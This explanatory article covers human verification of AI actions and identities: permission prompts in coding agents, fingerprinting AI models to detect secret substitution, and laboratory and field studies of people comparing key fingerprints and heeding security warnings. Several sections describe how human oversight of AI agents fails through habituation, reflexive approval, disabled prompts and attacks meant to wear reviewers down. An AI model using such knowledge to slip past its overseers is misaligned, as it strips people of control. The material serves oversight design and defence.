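# Human verification of AI outputs and identities under careless overseers

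## What a human check is and when it survives carelessness

Human verification means having a person confirm that something is correct, safe or genuine before it takes effect. For example, a doctor accepts or rejects a prescription that software proposes, and a border guard compares a face with a passport photo. The overseer is the person whose approval, comparison or rating a system relies on, and the verification step is the point at which that person has to judge. The European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk AI systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight.

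*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. A careless overseer means no harm but approves without reading, skips the check or switches it off. How much damage this does depends mostly on what else can stop a bad item before it takes effect.

### Three things people check

One thing a human can check is an AI system's output or its next action. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks in many steps and can run commands or edit files. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it stops before a command and shows the developer a permission prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse the command. In the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026)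 observe that nobody can approve every step of a long task. They want human decisions at defined points, matched to how risky and how reversible the action is.

People also check who or what is answering them, for example by asking whether a voice on the phone is a machine. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people put that question to AI systems, cites earlier work that collected over 2,500 phrasings of "Are you a robot?" and a finding that listeners correctly identify AI-generated speech only 60% of the time. Software developers face a similar problem when they pay a reseller for a named model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) notes that they send text and get text back, with no proof of which model produced it. When a reseller secretly serves a different model, usually a cheaper one, this is called model substitution.

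The last is a cryptographic fingerprint. Each one-to-one chat in the messaging app Signal has a "safety number". To check that nobody is intercepting their messages, two friends open it on both phones, then scan each other's code or compare the digits aloud. Signal's *What is a safety number?* recommends doing this in person if possible.

### What the digits prove

Public-key cryptography gives each user a public key, which can be shared with anyone, and a private key, which stays secret. In the simplest arrangement, anyone can use Ben's public key to encrypt a message that only his private key can decrypt. Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The private key signs the data and the public key verifies the signature, according to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency.

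Encryption and signatures both depend on having the right public key. Suppose Ana wants to write to Ben, and her app fetches Ben's key from a server. An attacker who controls the server instead supplies a key whose private half the attacker holds, and does the same to Ben when he fetches Ana's key. Ana's messages now go to the attacker, who reads them, re-encrypts them with Ben's real key and sends them on. Both phones show working encryption. Signatures don't help, because Ana would be verifying them with the attacker's key. NIST calls this a *man-in-the-middle attack (MitM)*, in which an attacker sits between two parties to intercept or alter what passes between them.

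Comparing the keys would expose the swap, but keys are long. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. According to NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, it must be infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, or two inputs that produce the same one. A key fingerprint is the hash of a key, sometimes with other data mixed in, shown as digits, words or a picture. *Defending Against Attack on the Cloned* (2024) describes how Signal hashes identifiers together with the two devices' long-term public keys. The attacker's key produces a different string, and the attacker can't practically make a key that produces the right one.

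That guarantee depends on comparing the whole string. If someone checks only the first four digits, an attacker can find a matching key in about ten thousand tries. Users also have to compare the digits over a channel that the attacker doesn't control, or the attacker can change the digits too. The number doesn't establish who Ben is, as Signal's help page warns. Ana connects the key to Ben by seeing Ben's face or recognizing Ben's voice. Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* describes a software check that spares users the comparison for some contacts.

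### Exact matches and statistical ones

Researchers also use "fingerprint" in a different sense. Model fingerprinting uses statistics to infer which AI model wrote a given output.

Bruckner's method, for example, relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly, each in its own way. A model asked many times for a random number between 1 and 100 will give certain numbers too often. Bruckner collected such one-word answers from 165 models, using ten tasks in four languages. To test whether a service really runs model X, an auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of X, measures the distance between the two distributions, and accepts the claim if the distance is below a threshold.

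Any threshold allows two kinds of error: false acceptance, which here means passing an impostor model, and false rejection, which means refusing something good. A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Bruckner estimated both rates by comparing halves of the same model's answers with each other, and then with halves from other models. The two rates were equal at 7.3%, and at 10.6% with a shorter test of about 120 questions.

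An error rate like that can mislead an auditor. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services secretly run another model. If the test errs 7.3% of the time in each direction, it flags about 46 of those 50 and about 69 of the 950 honest services, so about six in ten alarms are false. Even a perfectly attentive auditor would get these results, because the errors come from the method. When someone compares two key fingerprints, the strings either match or they don't, so a wrong verdict is the reader's own error.

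A statistical match is also weaker evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers and found that 45.83% failed fingerprint verification. It treats a match with another model as evidence of substitution, but not proof. Even if an endpoint passes, the reseller can change models the following week.

### Careless, unskilled or malicious

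Of the three forms of carelessness, approving without reading is the hardest to see from outside, because reflexive and considered approvals look identical in a log. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which makes it hard to believe that they read the prompts as carefully.

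Signal and WhatsApp accept the first key that arrives and leave users to compare key fingerprints themselves. *Sounds Good?* (2024) concludes from earlier studies that people almost never do. The effect of skipping a check depends on the system's default. A system that fails closed blocks the action until someone completes the check, so skipping it causes delay and annoyance. If the system proceeds anyway, skipping the check has the same effect as approving the action.

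Once a user disables the check, every later item skips it. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. Standing permissions can have a similar effect. 43% of users of the command-line version have rules that let any Python or Node.js program run, which in practice is close to allowing everything.

Lack of skill is a separate problem from carelessness. Sterz and colleagues list four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An unskilled overseer lacks the knowledge and may read every word without seeing what is wrong. A malicious one has the wrong intentions. Carelessness is mostly a failure of self-control, which in their account includes the ability to keep paying attention. Their example is a person who supervises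 a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal mind wanders. Carelessness can also overlap with bad intentions. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) puts a saboteur hired as an overseer at the extreme end of bad intentions and, at the milder end, a worker whose motivation and attention have eroded under poor conditions.

Ignorance and carelessness need different remedies. Training can help someone who doesn't know what a dangerous command looks like, but it does little for someone who does know and has stopped looking.

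Two well-studied tendencies push ordinary people in that direction. One is habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt or warning that a person sees repeatedly. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) describe evidence of it in brain responses and behaviour in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. *When information security depends on font size* notes that habituation can even extend to a new warning that resembles familiar ones.

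Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestions and alerts over other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard definition, which separates errors of commission (following bad advice) from errors of omission (overlooking a problem because no alert appeared). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than people working without it. When the software was correct, it cut errors by 58.8%. Even a careful overseer can have this bias, studying the screen closely but looking only where the software points.

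### Where a check breaks

*A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) gives designers a checklist for finding the weak points in any security task that depends on a person. The main checks are whether the person notices the message, understands it, is motivated to act on it and is able to. For example, Signal's alert that a safety number has changed can fail at each of these points.

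Ana has to notice the alert and pay attention long enough to take it in. Cranor cites an eye-tracking study in which most people never looked for the lock icon in their browser. Ana then has to understand that a changed number could mean someone is intercepting, and that she should compare again.

Motivating Ana to check is harder. A change usually happens because the contact has a new phone or has reinstalled the app, so her past alerts were probably all false alarms, and she is in the middle of arranging dinner. Cranor observes that false alarms make people take an indicator less seriously, and that people ignore security messages when delay bothers them more than risk does. Finally, Ana must be able to act, which she cannot do if Ben is abroad and she has no other way to reach him.

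Even a willing and able person can fail at the last moment. Cranor borrows the psychologist James Reason's division of human error into slips, lapses and mistakes. Ana slips if she taps "Mark as verified" by accident. Forgetting to call Ben is a lapse. Ana makes a mistake if she asks Ben to send the number through the chat she is worried about, because that plan cannot work even when she carries it out correctly.

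In this framework, carelessness mainly affects noticing and motivation, while lack of skill mainly affects understanding and ability. Cranor offered the framework as a conceptual aid and left its validation to later work, so it can help designers find likely failures but doesn't provide failure rates. Its most consequential advice is that designers should first list every point where the system depends on a person, then automate what they can, and only then try to help people with the rest. If people still fail too often, designers should reconsider automation, including imperfect automation they rejected earlier. For example, early antivirus programs asked the user what to do about each virus, but later ones quarantined or repaired the file automatically.

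### How much harm gets through

A simple formula connects the overseer's attention to the damage:

expected harm = N × b × (1 − d) × m × L

N is the number of actions submitted for approval, and b is the share of them that are bad. The detection rate d is the share of bad actions the overseer catches. m is the share of missed bad actions that also get past every other safeguard, such as a second reviewer, an automatic filter or a backup that undoes the damage. L is the average loss per bad action that gets through.

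Take 10,000 actions of which 0.1% are bad, which makes ten bad actions.

| Overseer's detection rate | Nothing else stops a missed item (m = 1) | Other safeguards stop 95% (m = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9 | 1 × L | 0.05 × L |
| d = 0.1 | 9 × L | 0.45 × L |
| d = 0 | 10 × L | 0.5 × L |

When the overseer is the only safeguard, the harm that gets through rises ninefold as detection falls from 90% to 10%. A 10% detection rate is plausible, since paid testers in an Anthropic experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Falling from that level to catching nothing adds little further harm. An overseer who approves everything, but is backed by safeguards that stop 95% of what gets past, lets through half as much harm as an overseer who catches 90% with no other safeguards.

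A design is safe under carelessness if the expected harm stays within a stated limit even when the overseer approves everything without looking. This can be tested by setting d to zero in the formula and comparing the result with the limit. The result depends on L as much as on the safeguards. With a limit of $10,000, ten bad actions that each cost $500 of lost work total $5,000, so the design passes without any safeguards. If each action instead leaks a customer database at a cost of $2 million, the expected harm is $1 million even with m at 0.05, and the design fails.

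This test is demanding. Careful overseers still reduce harm, since at any given m one who catches nine bad items in ten removes nine tenths of it, but the test measures only the harm that would remain without their care. Some designs will fail for good reason. Cranor notes that people can sometimes judge context that software cannot capture, such as whether an email attachment looks odd coming from a particular colleague. Where no other safeguard can do that job, m stays near 1, and the designer has to reduce the number of risky actions or the damage that each can do. The formula also ignores false rejections, so a system that refused everything would score zero, the best possible result.

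Its factors are also not independent. Habituation tends to lower d as N grows. An attacker can raise b and lower d together, and Bengio and colleagues cite Google DeepMind researchers who expect attacks designed to wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. A malicious overseer may also be able to sabotage the other safeguards, so a design that passes at d = 0 is not guaranteed to withstand malice.

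Carelessness can raise m too, if the setting that turns off the prompts also turns off the safeguards behind them. Anthropic ran into this problem with users' standing permissions. In auto mode, a classifier (a model trained to spot dangerous actions) reviews commands in the user's place. A rule allowing every Python program would have let commands skip that review, so auto mode ignores such rules.

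## Laboratory tests of people comparing key fingerprints

Comparing key fingerprints is the easiest of these checks to study in a laboratory, because researchers can show people pairs that they know match or differ and count the mistakes. In experiments published between 2009 and 2023, people missed from under 3% to 72% of forged strings, depending on the format, the quality of the forgery and how they received the two strings.

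### The near-match attack

Ana's and Ben's phones each show their safety number as 60 digits in twelve groups of five. If an attacker has replaced Ben's key on Ana's phone, the digits derived from that key differ between the two screens, and Ana or Ben has to notice the difference.

A random replacement key is easy to notice because nearly all the digits of its fingerprint differ from those of Ben's. The attacker therefore generates many keys and keeps one whose fingerprint matches Ben's in the places where people look. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* (Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie, 2023) cites eye-tracking evidence that people pay most attention to the start of a string and progressively less to the rest. Several researchers suspect that people favour both ends and neglect the middle.

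Many older tools show fingerprints in hexadecimal, which has sixteen symbols (0–9 and A–F). A random key's fingerprint has a one in sixteen chance of matching any given character, so each additional character an attacker wants to match multiplies the expected number of keys they must try by 16.

| Hexadecimal characters matched | Expected tries | Time at a million tries per second |
|---|---|---|
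| 4 | 65,536 | under a tenth of a second |
| 8 | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 12 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 9 years |
| 16 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |

Designers can slow down each attempt to forge a fingerprint. Signal and WhatsApp repeat the hash 5,200 times, which adds about as much work for an attacker as three more hexadecimal characters would. The email encryption standard OpenPGP makes attempts faster because its fingerprint covers the key's creation time. An attacker can keep one key and try different creation times, which is quicker than generating new keys.

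Attackers also need far fewer tries if some of the matching bits can fall anywhere. In *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016) considered an attacker who matches 80 bits of a 112-bit fingerprint: the first 24, the last 24 and any 32 of the 64 in between. Matching 80 particular bits would take about 2⁸⁰ tries, but because any 32 of the middle bits will do, the attacker has a 66% chance of success with 2⁴⁹ tries.

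Similar fingerprints also occur by chance. *Investigation of the Security and Usability of Visual and Verbal Public Key* (Livsey, 2023) gives the example of two real keys on public servers with the fingerprints "ALIKEE FLATTERER CURD ROAN CALCOMP" and "ALIKEE FLATTERER COMPLECTED FEELINGLY CALCOMP". An attacker targeting a particular victim can't count on such a coincidence, because the search has to match a given fingerprint.

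### Words, digits and pictures

*A Study of User-Friendly Hash Comparison Schemes* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2009), an early comparison of nine formats, had 436 people judge whether pairs matched. A quarter of the pairs were near matches that the researchers made by hand, for example by swapping two neighbouring characters. Base32, a mix of letters and digits, and three kinds of picture did well. But the codes carried only 22 to 28 bits, and an attacker can fully match a 24-bit code in about 17 million tries. Codes that short are safe only where the protocol stops an attacker from searching for a match, as in some calling apps.

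Dechand and colleagues tested fingerprints long enough to resist a search for a matching key. They recruited 1,047 people through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and showed them one fingerprint on a business card and another on a picture of a phone. Participants clicked to say whether the two matched. Each person used four of the six text formats and made 40 scored comparisons, four of which included a forged fingerprint, one per format.

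| Format | Forgeries accepted | Identical pairs rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexadecimal | 10.4% | 0.5% | 11.2 s |
| Words from the PGP list | 8.8% | 0.5% | 13.0 s |
| Base32 | 8.5% | 2.6% | 10.2 s |
| Digits | 6.3% | 0.3% | 10.6 s |
| Words from the Peerio list | 5.8% | 0.4% | 8.7 s |
| Generated sentences | 3.0% | 1.5% | 12.3 s |

The sentences are grammatical but meaningless, such as "Your line works for this kind power cruelly." They did significantly better than every other format except the Peerio words. Hexadecimal did significantly worse than digits, Peerio words and sentences, but its difference from Base32 and the PGP words could be due to chance. In a separate experiment with 400 people, the researchers split hexadecimal strings into character groups of different sizes and found no significant effect on missed forgeries.

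These forgeries were probably better than a real attacker could produce. The researchers made them hard to spot by changing only whole characters, which left about 20 of the 28 hexadecimal characters intact, including six at each end. Finding such a close match takes around 2⁶⁷ tries, far more than the 2⁴⁹ in their cost estimate. At the 2009 prices they quote for a deliberately slow hash, 2⁴⁹ tries would cost about a billion dollars and 2⁶⁷ over $200 trillion. A fast hash would be much cheaper to attack, but Livsey also thinks such forgeries are likely infeasible in practice.

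Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017) found much higher error rates in *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* They gave 661 people fingerprints in one of eight text and picture formats, under various configurations, and simulated an attacker who can make 2⁶⁰ attempts. The attack succeeded 6% of the time against the best configuration and 72% against the worst. Asking people to pick the matching fingerprint from several options worked poorly, even though it seems like a way to force attention.

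In Livsey's summary of the text results, people missed 6% of attacks on sentences, 14% on words, 21% on hexadecimal and 35% on digits. Sentences performed best in both large studies. People did better with digits than with hexadecimal in Dechand's experiment but worse in Tan's, so the evidence for digits, which Signal and WhatsApp use, is mixed. Tan's numeric strings were longer, at 48 digits against 34, which may explain some of the difference. Turner and colleagues suggest that Dechand's participants were also unusually attentive, which is plausible because another 931 people started the main task and gave up, mostly after a few comparisons.

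Pictures varied even more. Tan's participants missed 10% of attacks on the text-character drawings of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, and 12% on abstract images from a program called Vash. Cartoon unicorns did far worse, at 54%. (Livsey's table has the unicorn and Vash figures the other way round, but Azimpourkivi, Topkara and Carbunar (2020), in *Human Distinguishable Visual Key Fingerprints*, give 12% for Vash and report that it outperformed the unicorns.)

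With most picture formats, two different keys can produce images that people can't tell apart. Azimpourkivi and colleagues tried to prevent this. They trained one neural network to predict whether people would see two images as different, and used it to train a second network that draws landscapes. An error-correcting code turns a one-bit difference between keys into differences in many of the features that control the landscape. Even an attacker who matched all but one of 123 bits succeeded only 1.7% of the time, and people took 2.7 seconds on average to compare a forged pair. In their largest test, with 402 million simulated attacks, people looked only at pairs that the first network had flagged as too similar, so the test would have missed any forgery that people couldn't tell from the original but the network rated as different.

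### Comparing at a distance

The online studies showed both strings side by side on one screen, which makes comparing them easier than it is for friends in different cities. In *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications*, Shirvanian, Saxena and George (2017) had 25 university students compare codes in real messaging apps. Each student did six tasks in random order, three with an examiner sitting next to them and three with the examiner in another room. Each task had two matching codes and three wrong ones: one with a single wrong character, one with a wrong block and one that was wrong throughout.

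When the students compared numeric codes side by side, they accepted under 3% of the wrong ones, or two errors in 75 trials. When the examiner sent WhatsApp's 60 digits by text message, they accepted about 40% of wrong codes, because they had to remember the digits while switching between two apps on one phone. They accepted 60% of codes with a single wrong digit and 7% of codes that were completely different. They also rejected 23% of matching codes.

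In Shirvanian's study, hearing the code over a call led to fewer false acceptances, at 26%, and no false rejections. Livsey later found that people who listened to a code made more false rejections than people who read it, whether the code was in words or digits. The results don't directly contradict each other, since Shirvanian's readers had to switch between apps. Shirvanian's sample of 25 people was also small. The difference in false acceptances between near and remote comparison was statistically significant, but the differences among the remote methods weren't.

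An attacker who can alter part of the channel could make some of these forgeries without searching for a special key. For example, if the sender splits the code across several text messages, the attacker can replace some of them with digits that the recipient expects. Shirvanian and colleagues describe a similar attack that uses recordings of someone reading digits aloud.

They also calculate that if two people each have a 40% chance of error, an attacker who needs to fool only one of them succeeds 64% of the time (0.4 + 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4). This assumes that the two people err independently and that whoever spots the mismatch doesn't warn the other, though friends comparing codes over a call probably would.

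In the baseline task, the students scanned a square barcode and the app did the comparison, so they had no digits to read. One student still reported a match when the app had found a mismatch.

### Why longer strings help less than expected

Turner and colleagues studied the effect of fingerprint length alone. They recruited 186 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed 162, after dropping two who didn't finish and 22 who accepted obviously different strings. Each person compared 20 pairs of fingerprints, all of the same length (20, 40 or 60 digits). Twelve pairs were identical, four were unrelated and four were forgeries that differed in one group of five digits, just past the midpoint.

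Each person's key determines half of a Signal or WhatsApp number, and the researchers assumed that the attacker forges one half. For the 60-digit number, that means matching 25 of the 30 digits in that half.

| Digits shown | Search for a perfect forgery | Search for a forgery with one wrong group | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2⁴⁶ | 2²⁹ | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| 40 | 2⁷⁹ | 2⁶² | 30.9% | 2.7% |
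| 60 | 2¹¹² | 2⁹⁵ | 43.5% | 2.0% |

The search figures include the 5,200 repetitions of the hash. Leaving five digits unmatched cuts the computation needed for the search by a factor of 100,000 at every length, but the resulting forgery fools people in 13% of comparisons at 20 digits and 44% at 60. Turner and colleagues therefore argue that the 60-digit number gives roughly 96 bits of security, not the 112 its designers intended.

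The timings suggest that many people didn't read the longer strings in full. The median time for an identical pair rose from 5.7 seconds at 20 digits to 10.7 at 60, less than double for three times the digits. The fastest quarter of people spent at most 5.0 seconds per identical pair at 60 digits, almost the same as the fastest quarter at 20. With unrelated strings, the median was a little over three seconds at every length, presumably because people stopped at the first difference.

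Most of the misses also came from a minority. Of the 54 people who saw 60 digits, 21 caught all four forgeries and 17 caught none. Those 17 account for 68 of the 94 misses. The average miss rate of 43.5% therefore describes few individuals well, because some people read as far as the middle of the fingerprint while others apparently never do.

Longer codes are still safer, even when people compare them carelessly. Dividing the work of finding a forgery by the share of people it fools gives the work an attacker needs per person fooled. Going from 20 digits to 60 multiplies that work by about 3 × 10¹⁹, compared with the 10²⁰ expected from the added digits alone, so carelessness removes about two thirds of the extra protection. At a trillion hashes per second, the forgery in the 60-digit test would take more than a billion years to find. An attacker with enough computing power to find it could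 easily produce a 20-digit forgery that matches exactly, which even a perfect reader couldn't catch.

The experiment also can't fully separate the effects of length and similarity. One wrong group makes up a quarter of a 20-digit string but only a twelfth of a 60-digit one, so the longer strings were also closer matches. The wrong group began a line in the 40-digit string but fell inside a line in the 20- and 60-digit strings. A real interception in both directions would require forging both halves, which would leave two wrong groups to spot.

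Turner and colleagues tested forgeries with one wrong group and strings that were wrong throughout, but nothing in between. An attacker who matched only 15 of the 30 digits would need about 2⁶² hashes, which is far closer to feasible. The study didn't measure how many people would accept such a forgery, though that number would be more useful to designers than the rates it did measure.

### Paid testers and ordinary users

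All participants in these studies were told to compare the fingerprints, and some were told why it mattered. Dechand's instructions warned that a mismatch could mean an eavesdropper. The experiments therefore measure how well people compare fingerprints when asked, not whether they would compare them without being asked.

Mismatches were far more common in these studies than in ordinary use. A Signal user may never see one, but they made up 60% of the pairs in Shirvanian's study, half in Hsiao's and 40% in Turner's. Dechand and colleagues found in a pilot that people who saw frequent attacks detected many more of them, so they cut the attack rate for the main experiment, though one in ten scored pairs was still a forgery. People tend to miss more of what they rarely see, so error rates in ordinary use are probably higher.

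Screening out inattentive participants shifts the results in the same direction. Excluding people who click at random makes sense when comparing formats, but it also removes careless overseers. Turner's 162 participants accepted 29% of forgeries across all three lengths. If the 22 people excluded for inattention had accepted every forgery, the figure would have been 38%.

Low stakes may make error rates higher in experiments than in real use. Someone paid $2 to compare made-up numbers has less reason to be careful than a journalist protecting a source. Shirvanian's students, sitting beside an examiner, accepted under 3% of wrong 60-digit codes, while Turner's unsupervised online workers accepted 43.5% of forgeries of the same length. The students' task was easier, because a third of their wrong codes were wrong throughout and the smaller errors were in random positions. But even if both of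 their mistakes were on the harder codes, they accepted only two in 50 of those. Supervision and motivation may explain much of the remaining gap, although no experiment has varied them while keeping the forgeries the same.

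## Security checks that users of deployed systems skip or misread

Outside the laboratory, users have to decide to check, find the right screen and know what a mismatch would mean. Most fail at one of these steps before they compare any digits.

### Server keys that nobody asked about

Programmers and system administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers. The first time they connect to a server, SSH displays the fingerprint of the server's key and a prompt to continue. They are supposed to confirm the fingerprint with whoever runs the server before typing "yes".

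Gutmann (2011), in *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, wanted to test near-match key forgeries on real users, and approached two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users. For a baseline, Gutmann asked the IT support staff how many people had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it changed. The staff could not recall or find a record of a single case in several years. Gutmann dropped the experiment because users who had not questioned a completely different key were unlikely to question a near match.

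This evidence is indirect. Support staff forget calls, and some users may have asked a colleague instead. Still, if even one user in a hundred had called once, staff would have had dozens of calls to remember. The users also had more technical knowledge than most people, so ignorance of computers doesn't explain the result.

An attacker can make the check even easier to skip. SSH shows a serious warning when a known server's key changes, but only a mild question when it encounters a key for the first time. Gutmann describes a tool that makes the server appear to use a different version of the protocol, which has its own keys, so the user gets the mild question instead of the warning.

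### Messaging users who checked the wrong thing

In *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016), Schröder, Huber and colleagues carried out a real interception on 28 computer science students in Vienna. Each student chatted over Signal with "Bob", a researcher in another room. Partway through, the researchers replaced Bob's key with an attacker's, and Signal stopped delivering messages until the student dealt with an error about the new key. The researchers instructed the students to verify Bob's identity and mentioned that they could invite him into the room.

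All 28 participants noticed the error, but only seven compared the keys correctly. Four accepted the new key without reading the message, and eight never reached the screen that displays the keys. Thirteen of the 21 who failed believed they had succeeded. Six of those thought accepting the new key counted as verification. Four had met Bob or asked him questions, one took the presence of keys on the screen as proof, and one asked Bob whether the chat was secure.

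Even among the seven participants who compared the keys correctly and saw Signal's mismatch warning, only three suspected an attack. One participant said, "Well great, and now what?" This was partly due to the app, which at the time showed two long keys with no instructions for comparing them.

In *Is that you, Alice?*, Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues (2017) put pairs of friends in separate rooms and had one send the other a credit card number, using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger in turn. The researchers told them to make sure that they were really talking to their friend and that nobody else could read the messages, and said that the app should have ways to help. Only two of the first 12 pairs ever found and completed the key check, and the success rate across the three apps was 14%.

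The other pairs did try to verify each other by making video calls, listening for a familiar voice and asking questions only the friend could answer. These are good ways to detect an impostor, but they don't detect an interception. If an attacker is relaying messages between Ana and Ben, Ana can call Ben, recognise his face and go back to a chat the attacker is still reading. The call reveals the interception only if they use it to compare the digits.

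Another 24 pairs first read a few slides explaining that a hacker could intercept messages and that friends should check that they see the same "key". The slides didn't explain how to find the check in any app. The success rate rose to 79%, with 96% on Viber, 79% on WhatsApp and 63% on Messenger. Participants took an average of 3.2 minutes to find the check and another 7.8 to complete it.

The 79% includes pairs who compared their keys in an unsafe way. Seven pairs on WhatsApp and ten on Messenger sent the key as a text through the same chat they were checking. At most 44 of the 72 attempts (61%) succeeded using a method that the researchers classed as secure. More than half of those successes were on Viber, which hides the key until the user starts a call, so everyone who completed the check there compared keys over a call.

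Nobody shows ordinary users slides telling them to compare keys, so *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* (Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues, 2018) tested a modified Signal that prompts them in the app. The 30 pairs of participants received no training and were offered a small bonus for secure behaviour. They found and completed the check faster than in the standard app, but many still didn't know what it was for. Someone who thinks the check is a setup step has no reason to stop talking when it fails.

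None of these studies measured how often people check without encouragement. Even the groups with the lowest success rates had instructions to verify the other person, and the researchers were watching. People who install an app to chat with their family presumably check much less often.

### Website signs that nobody missed

A web browser does the key comparison itself. When someone visits a bank over HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol, the browser checks a certificate that ties the bank's key to its web address. The user only has to notice whether the connection is encrypted and whether the address is right. For years browsers showed a lock icon to help with this.

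*The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007) tested whether people would notice if security indicators disappeared. The researchers asked 67 customers of one bank to log in repeatedly, and each time gave them a stronger clue that something was wrong.

| What the researchers changed | Entered their password anyway |
|---|---|
| Removed the lock and the "https" in the address | 63 of 63 |
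| Also removed the personal picture that the customer had chosen | 58 of 60 |
| Showed a full-page warning against continuing | 30 of 57 |

(The denominators shrink because the researchers dropped people whose behaviour they couldn't confirm.)

The bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in if their picture was missing. When the researchers replaced the picture with a notice that the feature was down for "maintanance", nearly everyone still logged in.

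Some participants used their own accounts, while others played a doctor with a made-up account. People with their own money at stake were significantly more careful overall. Eight of 22 of them continued past the full-page warning, compared with 22 of 35 role-players. Telling some role-players that their character cared about security didn't make them more careful. The difference between people using their own accounts and role-players supports the suspicion that low stakes inflate error rates in fingerprint experiments too. But real stakes made little difference when security signs were missing. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 still typed their password without the picture.

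Lock icons and personal pictures work only if the user notices when they are missing. A full-screen warning doesn't have that problem, and it does better in field data. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome users saw during normal browsing, and counted how often people clicked through to the site.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
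|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a fake site that steals passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded malware and phishing warnings, nearly all of which are correct. Akhawe and Felt took this as evidence against the popular idea that users ignore every warning. Certificate warnings are often false alarms, caused for example by a misconfigured site, so someone who reads one and clicks through may be making a reasonable decision.

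The 37-point gap between the two browsers on certificate warnings is harder to explain. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. If someone left one suspicious site but continued to a second one nine times, Firefox would record one click-through out of two warnings (50%) and Chrome nine out of ten (90%). Chrome also gave users no way past the warnings on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its figures leave out warnings that people might have taken more seriously. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this omission accounts for up to 15 of the 37 points. Habituation may explain some of the rest, since Chrome users saw the same warnings more often.

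Technical skill didn't reliably make people more cautious. Linux users, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. They may have thought the malware was unlikely to affect Linux, but they also clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, and Linux offers no protection against phishing.

Browsers later began showing a company's legal name next to its web address if the company had paid for an "extended validation" certificate, which required a more thorough identity check. In *The Web's Identity Crisis*, Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) hid these names from 1% of users of Chrome's standard release and compared them with another 1% who still saw the names. If people had relied on the names, some should have hesitated when a familiar one disappeared.

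People submitted forms at nearly the same rate with the name (43.45 per 100 page visits) as without it (43.49). They accepted Chrome's offers to fill in a saved credit card 55.5% of the time with the name and 55.9% without. Neither difference was significant. The sites in the experiment were genuine and otherwise looked normal, so the result applies best to a near-perfect copy of a site. A missing name might still prompt someone to look more closely at a site with an odd address.

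Thompson and colleagues also showed 1,242 survey participants a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC, in some cases with the wrong country next to the company's name. A fraudster could produce this by registering a company with the same name abroad. No more than 8% of Americans and 5% of Britons in any version mentioned something odd about the country, and the wrong country did not significantly affect how comfortable people felt logging in.

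The browser makers then removed the names. *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators* (O'Brien, 2019) announced that Chrome would move them to a panel that opens when the user clicks the lock. According to documentation from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the names did not protect users as intended. In *Intent to Ship*, Thayer and Hofmann (2019) planned the same change for Firefox and noted that Safari and Edge had already stopped showing the names.

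In 2023 Google announced that Chrome would replace the lock icon for HTTPS sites with a neutral settings icon. Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes the Chrome team as saying that only 11% of participants in its 2021 research understood precisely what the lock meant. The lock indicated an encrypted connection to the address shown, but many people thought it meant that the site was trustworthy. Nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS, so they also showed the lock, and people who misread it were worse off checking it than ignoring it.

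### Cryptocurrency, where one mistake can be final

Most of these failures did users no harm because there was no attacker. Cryptocurrency users, however, face attackers constantly, and no bank can reverse a payment sent to the wrong address.

A cryptocurrency address works much like a key fingerprint. On Ethereum, software hashes the owner's public key and displays part of the result as 40 hexadecimal characters. Few people read all 40, and many wallet apps shorten addresses to the first and last few characters, which encourages users to check only those.

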